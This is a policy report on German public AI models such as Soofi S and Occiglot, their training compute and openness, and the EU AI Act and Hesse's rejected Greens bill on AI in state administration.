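Training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, because for each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out the correction.

Take a dense model, in which all parameters are active, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens:

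1. It needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.
2. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁷.
3. The training takes 1.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 174 days.

The speed in the second step is assumed, but it can be checked against the figures for Soofi S. That model has 3.2 billion active parameters, and training it on 26.7 trillion tokens took about 5.1 × 10²³ operations. Over 253,000 processor-hours, that is 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. At this speed, the 100-billion-parameter model would take about 124 days to train on 1,000 chips, or eight months on the 512 that SOOFI used.

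The KI Bundesverband's estimate for an open German model of 70 to 100 billion parameters was less favourable, at 7.7 million processor-hours, or about 320 days on 1,000 chips. Real projects also lose time. Training Soofi S would have taken about 21 days on 512 chips at full use, but the run lasted 50 days.

The same formula, with the speed assumed in step 2, implies that fortythree's 280 chips in Darmstadt could train a model like Soofi S in about 53 days if nobody else used them. The dense model would take about 620 days. Hesse's machines are large enough to adapt models and perhaps to train small ones, but training a model of the size SOOFI first promised requires a bigger computer, so the directors' case for more computing power is strong on this point.

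The calculation also helps to explain why SOOFI and EUROPA chose mixture-of-experts designs. Only active parameters count towards the computing required, so Soofi S needed about a twelfth as much as the dense model. But The Decoder suggests that Soofi S's weak recall of facts comes from having so few active parameters.

### What is European about Occiglot and Soofi S

| Question | Occiglot | Soofi S |
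|---|---|---|
| Who makes the chips? | Nvidia (fortytwo) | Nvidia |
| Who owns the data centre? | GSI in Darmstadt (fortytwo) | Deutsche Telekom in Munich |
| Who trained the base model? | Mistral AI in France | The German consortium, with Nvidia's design and mostly Nvidia's data |
| Who can change the result? | Anyone, under Apache 2.0 | Anyone who accepts the access terms; final licence still to come in August 2026 |

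Both projects depend on American chips, and both used data centres under German control. They differ most in the base model. Mistral published the weights of its model but not the training data, so the Occiglot team could change the model but not rebuild it. Droste and colleagues say that others can reconstruct about 99 per cent of the data mixture for Soofi S. The main exception is the newspaper archive, whose licence does not allow them to pass on the text. The reconstructable share is enough to make Soofi S open-source rather than merely open-weight, once the model's licence is in place.

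Nvidia's large part in Soofi S weakens the model's claim to be "sovereign" less than it might seem, because Nvidia has already published the architecture and data and cannot withdraw them from anyone who has a copy. But if Nvidia stopped publishing, the consortium would have to find or make most of the English training data for a later model itself. Droste and colleagues had good reasons to build on Nvidia's work. Existing software could run the model from the first day, and a comparison with Nvidia's version shows what the German data added.

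Neither project produced a finished application. A company or ministry still has to build the chatbot or document search that its staff will use.

### For and against relying on open models

Publishing a model's training data lets outsiders find mistakes that only the developer could find if the data were secret, as happened with SOOFI. After the release, people outside the project searched the training data and found reworded questions from GPQA, a difficult science test that the consortium had used to evaluate the model. The consortium had not noticed because the model's GPQA score had risen at a normal pace during training. It dropped the test and recalculated the results for all 16 models in the comparison, and their ranking did not change.

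The second benefit is adaptation, without which Occiglot would not exist. Open models also have no single owner who can cut off every user. Jörg Bienert, who coordinates SOOFI, made this argument after the American restrictions of June 2026. In *Europe's AI sovereignty is being decided now* (Bienert, 2026), he also promised companies stable costs and more freedom to fit a model into their own systems.

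Releasing model weights also carries risks, because nobody can recall them and users can easily remove the safeguards, as Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns. For a model like Soofi S the added danger is probably small, since people who want to misuse AI can already download stronger models. It would be a more serious concern if the EUROPA consortium built a frontier model.

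Foreign open-weight models also offer all these benefits except the inspection of data, which weakens the case for training a European one. The best-known objection to relying on foreign models is that most of the popular ones are Chinese. The Centre for Future Generations argues that adopting them uncritically replaces one dependence with another. Baker (2026), in *Europe and Open Source AI*, notes that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that China may consider limits on access from abroad.

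The two kinds of dependence are not equal, however. After a ban, users could still run a Chinese model they had already downloaded and would lose access only to later versions. But they cannot tell what the developer censored or left out of the training data. A city that wants to summarise planning documents can test for most of the problems that matter to it, but a security agency may need to know how the model was made. For such uses, a model like Soofi S has an advantage.

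The other objection is that downloading a model does not teach anyone to build one. Baker, who co-founded the Mozilla project behind the Firefox browser, argues that users of an open model have the right to develop it further but may lack the experience to do so. She recommends an exit plan for any model whose developers do not let others take part in development. Hesse's rule that its administration should be able to exchange components partly provides for such an exit, but a ministry can only switch if someone has built a replacement.

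The best argument for SOOFI is what its team learned, whether or not Soofi S is better than its Chinese rivals. The team learned how to run hundreds of chips for weeks, found that a last stage of training brought no clear gain, and discovered how test questions can slip into the data. It published all of this, so other European groups can use it. But much of the skill stays with the people who did the work, and a grant of about a year does little to keep them together. Other German teams now have similar skills. In October 2026 Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, an open-weight model specialised in German, according to LeMagIT's *Kolibri : Aleph Alpha lance un LLM dédié aux organisations allemandes* (2026).

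Bienert wants to solve the funding problem by eventually transferring SOOFI to private owners, with European industrial companies paying for further development. He runs the Center for Sovereign AI, whose legal name is LEAM GmbH, so the 2021 initiative now has a company that could take part. Private funding might keep the team together, but SOOFI would again have an owner with reasons not to release the next model openly. Tarkowski and Sieker want European public models to stay open permanently, and Baker asks for safeguards that would keep publicly funded work in public use after a sale. Such conditions are best written into a contract before the transfer, while the state is still paying.

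## Rules for AI: the EU AI Act and Hesse's draft law

Anyone who trains a large model in Europe, or uses AI to make decisions about people, has to comply with the EU AI Act. In 2025 the Greens in the Hessian state parliament proposed an additional law for AI in the state's administration, and Kristian Kersting testified on it.

### What the Act requires

The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets duties for other AI according to its use. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or serves a purpose listed in an annex, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or deciding on public benefits. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for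 its purpose. A public authority must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and must have competent staff oversee it.

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, whatever their customers do with the models. They must:

- document the model for regulators
- inform companies that build on it
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

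Open-source providers are exempt from the two documentation duties, but still need the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights and basic information about the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. They don't have to publish the training data itself, so a model can qualify even if it counts only as open-weight under a stricter definition of open source.

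The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

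The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules because the technical standards that companies need were late.

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 text | Commission's proposal of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
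| High-risk uses listed in the annex | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the latest |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

For an authority that uses AI to decide on benefits, the later date would mean up to 16 more months to prepare.

### Where a 100-billion-parameter model falls

Training the dense model from the earlier calculation, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 60 per cent of the threshold. The Act therefore does not presume systemic risk, and an open-source release could qualify for the exemption. The same model would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. The SOOFI consortium trained its much smaller model on 26.7 trillion. With that many tokens, the 100-billion-parameter model would need 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and its provider would face the additional duties.

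Training Soofi S took about a twentieth of the threshold compute, so the Act's heaviest duties are no obstacle to the kind of model German public projects have trained so far. They are more likely to affect EUROPA, the planned European model with more than 400 billion parameters, depending on how many of these are active at once.

### Occiglot as preparation for the Act

Kersting is partly right that Occiglot prepared the centre to build models that comply with the Act. The provider of an open model mainly has to know where its data comes from, whether the rights holders have objected to its use, and how to describe it publicly. The Occiglot team had practised part of this by collecting text in many European languages.

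But Occiglot was not a test of compliance. The team released it before the Act was in force, and adapted Mistral's model instead of training one from scratch. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, someone who adapts another developer's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the original computing. If the original figure is unknown, the limit for an ordinary model is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. Even if a single Occiglot model had seen all 700 billion additional tokens, the calculation would be:

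6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.9 × 10²² operations

By this measure, the Occiglot team would not have had a provider's duties at all.

Soofi S supports Kersting's claim better. Its team trained it from scratch using more than 10²³ operations, which the guidelines treat as a sign of a general-purpose model, and can account for nearly all of its training data. Whether it qualifies for the open-source exemption depends on its final licence.

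### The Greens' bill

The Greens, who are in opposition in Hesse, submitted their bill (Drucksache 21/2273) on 26 May 2025. In Fraktion BÜNDNIS 90/DIE GRÜNEN's *Gesetz zur Anwendung von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung (HKIVerwG)*, they argued that the police and tax offices, among others, were already using AI without transparency rules or democratic control. Their main proposals were:

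- Authorities could train AI on their own data, but on personal data only if training would otherwise fail or take disproportionate effort.
- Officials could let AI prepare a decision, but had to check that the result was plausible.
- AI could take some decisions alone. Where the law leaves the authority discretion, this would require a settled practice that already determines the outcome.
- Authorities had to enter every AI system in a public register within a month of starting to use it.
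- A central contact point for AI, abbreviated ZAKI, would supervise the systems under Hesse's data protection commissioner.
- People affected could demand that a human take the decision again.

The parliament's digital committee heard experts on 6 November 2025. According to the Hessischer Landtag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2025), the data protection commissioner, Alexander Roßnagel, said that authorities lacked a legal basis for much of what they might want to do with AI. A private company that trains a model on personal data can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests" under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but an authority cannot, and it needs a specific law for health data and other sensitive information. Hamburg had already passed rules on AI in its administration, and Baden-Württemberg and Berlin were preparing some.

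Hesse's association of towns and municipalities considered the bill unnecessary. In its written statement, printed in the Hessischer Landtag's *Ausschussvorlage DDA 21/2* (2025), it cited a 2024 judgment in which the Federal Administrative Court accepted a general clause as a sufficient basis for data processing that barely affects fundamental rights. That reasoning covers a word processor with AI features, but not training on health records or fully automated decisions, where Roßnagel's argument is harder to answer.

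The AI Act imposes duties on users of high-risk systems, so Roßnagel went too far when he said that it does not regulate the use of AI at all. The digital policy association D64 also pointed to the right to an explanation under Article 86, in a statement in the Hessischer Landtag's *Ausschussvorlage DDA 21/2 Teil 2* (2025). The Act, however, leaves open whether an authority may use AI to process a citizen's data in the first place.

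### Kersting's view: a good step, but too cautious

The committee listed Kersting under "hessian.AI (TU Darmstadt)". He called the bill a positive and important step and praised its emphasis on transparency and citizens' rights. He also agreed that the administration should bring its own values into AI systems instead of just adopting other people's technology. But he thought the Greens treated AI mainly as a risk, and he wanted a law that "does not only slow things down, but enables".

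Oliver Stirböck of the FDP, who agreed with Kersting's criticism, asked him for his main reasons. Kersting answered that legislators naturally want to protect themselves against risks, that AI changes quickly, and that something should not be regulated automatically because it is labelled "AI". He did not name a clause that overstated a danger. His criticism is weak as a description of the whole bill, which also instructed authorities to use AI wherever it improved their work. Bitkom welcomed this as clear permission.

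He was more cautious than the Greens about fully automated decisions, which they would have allowed. In his written statement of 24 October, he proposed as a guiding principle that AI may prepare decisions but should not decide about people on its own. The regional trade union federation, DGB Hessen-Thüringen, argued in the Hessischer Landtag's *Ausschussvorlage DDA 21/2 Teil 3* (2025) that fully automated decisions contradict the priority of human action promised in the bill's first section.

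In his written statement, he also supported the AI Act's risk-based approach, since a chatbot that answers simple questions needs different treatment from a system that helps decide on benefits. He considered the Act a comprehensive framework and asked Hesse not to check the same system twice. He also repeated his case for public investment, warning that if Hesse only regulated, without investing in its own skills, open models and infrastructure, it risked becoming dependent on international companies.

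### Black boxes and two levels of explanation

Kersting objected to the term "black boxes", which the Greens had used for AI systems in their explanatory notes. A decision tree, for example, reaches its result through a series of questions that anyone can follow. He is right that a law should distinguish between types of system. But he also said that the discussion was really about large language models, which he called increasingly controllable and traceable. The distinction helps least with these models, because much of what they do is still unexplained, and a citizen whose application is rejected needs to know the reason.

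Kersting's practical proposal was better. He wanted a general explanation for everyone of what the AI does and why an authority uses it, and technical documentation for specialists on how it works and where its limits are. The Greens had already planned short, user-friendly explanations of high-risk systems in the register. Kersting wanted an accessible information portal instead of just a duty to register.

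Philipp Richter, who spoke for the data protection commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate, was more worried about the officials than about the explanations. He said people tend to accept a computer's results unchecked, and staff with many cases and little time would be under strong pressure to do so. He wanted specific checks and a documented checklist instead of a general duty to check that results were plausible. He also cited news reports that current models err in up to 40 per cent of cases. That figure is a poor guide to administrative work, where the error rate varies by task, but his point about staff does not depend on it.

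The DGB described the same problem from the employees' side. Staff could check every result properly and save little time, or check superficially and risk mistakes, and it was unclear who would be liable. It may also be harder to decide against a machine's advice than to decide without any. Kersting proposed training for officials and the public, because he believed that trust comes from understanding as well as control. Training is useful, but it doesn't give officials more time to check each case.

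### The right to a human decision

The Greens took the right to have a human reconsider a decision, called the *KI-Rüge*, from Schleswig-Holstein. It would have worked like this:

1. An authority takes a decision by AI alone, or an official takes one that a high-risk or profiling system has prepared.
2. The person affected has one month to object, free of charge.
3. If the objection is admissible, the law treats the original decision as if the authority had never announced it.
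4. A human takes a new decision, and must also check the information that the software prepared.

Roßnagel and Richter argued that this right was a condition for automation. The GDPR generally forbids purely automated decisions with serious effects on a person. A state can allow them only with safeguards that include at least the chance to have a human intervene. Richter added that many areas of German administration no longer have an objection procedure, so without the *KI-Rüge*, people would have to go to court.

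Bitkom and the association of Hessian cities feared strategic objections and delays, for instance to building permits and grants with deadlines. Their criticism is stronger against the third step than against the right itself, because the GDPR requires human intervention but does not require the original decision to lapse at once. The Greens also went beyond the ban on purely automated decisions by including decisions that an official had already made with the help of AI.

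It was unclear from experience elsewhere how often people would object. Roßnagel said nobody had used the right in Schleswig-Holstein, but he didn't know whether authorities there made any automated decisions. Peter Parycek of the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS reported that Austria pays family allowance automatically and receives very few queries. But people rarely complain about receiving money, so this is little help in predicting how they would respond to refusals.

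Kersting agreed with the right in principle. He called it normal to be able to complain and said he did not want to live in a space without law. But he worried about a flood of objections, which he compared to an attack that overloads a computer with requests. He suggested that AI could estimate whether an objection would succeed, or help citizens improve their applications beforehand. The second idea is less risky, because if officials used the estimates to decide which objections deserved attention, the AI would influence the review that is supposed to correct it.

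### The experimentation clause

In his written statement, Roßnagel had suggested an experimentation clause, which would let authorities depart from a rule for a limited time and in a limited area to test whether the rule was needed. When Nina Eisenhardt of the Greens asked about it, Kersting called it "extremely important", if only as a message to developers that they might have some flexibility.

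His example was a large application to the federal economics ministry for a sovereign AI project, probably SOOFI. He said the Fraunhofer partners' first question had been about copyright, so the group was talking about the system instead of building it. He thought they could ask such questions during development or at the end.

The clause would not have solved this problem. Roßnagel had just explained that Hesse can waive only its own law, not the AI Act, the GDPR or federal data protection law. Copyright also falls under federal and EU law. Leaving the question until the end is also risky, because removing a text's influence from a finished model is difficult and may require retraining.

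The clause could still have been useful for Hessian rules on administrative procedure. Richter supported supervised trials of this kind within the limits of European law. But the DGB criticised a state rule that gives staff councils no say in certain new digital procedures during their trial phase. Unless that rule changes, more trials could mean more AI projects that employees cannot influence.

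### Who should supervise and who should advise

In his testimony, Kersting said the contact point should be a real centre of expertise, with researchers involved and the ability to test systems. His written list of partners included hessian.AI, DFKI and the AI Quality & Testing Hub. When Eisenhardt asked whether hessian.AI should host this expertise, Kersting said no, because it is an association of universities and neither its legal form nor its purpose suits a service unit. He said it could offer technical advice and some computing power.

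Parycek warned against having one body both supervise and promote AI. He doubted that one organisation could enforce the law, as a data protection authority does, and also get new systems into use, as an innovation centre does. Roßnagel replied that the AI Act defines high-risk systems by their danger to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the authority that already protects those rights was the best supervisor. "Without protection of fundamental rights, no innovation", he said. Parycek then clarified that he agreed on supervision and wanted only the innovation work to go to another body. His distinction is also a good objection to Kersting's plan, since a contact point that helps an authority design a system should not be the only body that later tests it.

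Roßnagel also criticised the federal government's draft law to enforce the AI Act in Germany. The draft gave supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. He considered it unconstitutional for the agency to supervise Hessian schools, universities or police, because the states are responsible for them. Bijan Kaffenberger, a member of the governing SPD, saw advantages in a single supervisor for a subject as large as AI. Asked whether Hesse should legislate before the federal law was final, Kersting said he was the wrong person to answer.

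### The proposed safety institute

Kersting proposed a Hessian AI Safety Institute (HAISI), which he described in writing as a second pillar beside the contact point. The contact point would advise and test in practice, while HAISI would develop methods for building social, legal and ethical values into AI. At the hearing he added that Britain and America already had such institutes, and that society needed technical as well as legal examination of what AI can do.

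The comparison was already out of date. In February 2025 Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, directed it towards threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US government turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which focuses on national security and the competitiveness of American AI. Both institutes test the most capable models, often under agreements with the companies that make them. HAISI, as Kersting described it, would have been closer to a research institute for AI and values.

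That may suit Hesse better, since a single German state would struggle to get similar access to unreleased American models. But Hesse already has ZEVEDI for the ethical and legal questions of digitalisation and the AI Quality & Testing Hub for testing. Kersting did not explain which gap HAISI would fill between them, what it would cost or what powers it would have.

### What became of the bill

On 14 April 2026 the Greens submitted an amendment (*Änderungsantrag*) that, in their words, implemented the improvements suggested during the hearing. It limited the register mainly to high-risk systems and fully automated decisions, which addressed industry complaints about bureaucracy. It also required authorities to anonymise personal data before training, as the DGB had asked, and closed a gap that Richter had pointed out in the rule on discretion. It did not include HAISI or an experimentation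 clause.

On 23 April, the committee adopted the amendment with only the Greens in favour and everyone else abstaining (Hessischer Landtag, committee *Beschlussprotokoll*, 2026). The governing CDU and SPD then joined the AfD and the FDP in recommending that parliament reject the amended bill. After another round in committee, parliament rejected it in third reading on 20 May 2026 (Hessischer Landtag, plenary *Beschlussprotokoll*, 2026).

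The minutes record no reasons, but a likely one came up at the hearing. D64 had recommended guidelines and training instead of a separate state law, to avoid duplicating European and federal rules. Michelle Kraft of the CDU and Kaffenberger of the SPD told its representative they agreed. House of Policy, a consultancy, had warned that changes to the AI Act could soon make parts of the bill obsolete, and the Commission proposed such changes 13 days after the hearing.

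In August 2026 the government published its AI strategy for the administration, in which the digital minister, Kristina Sinemus, called data protection and freedom from discrimination "non-negotiable", according to the Hessisches Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation. A strategy can set out how officials should use AI responsibly, but if Roßnagel is right, only a law can authorise them to train AI on sensitive personal data or to let it decide alone.
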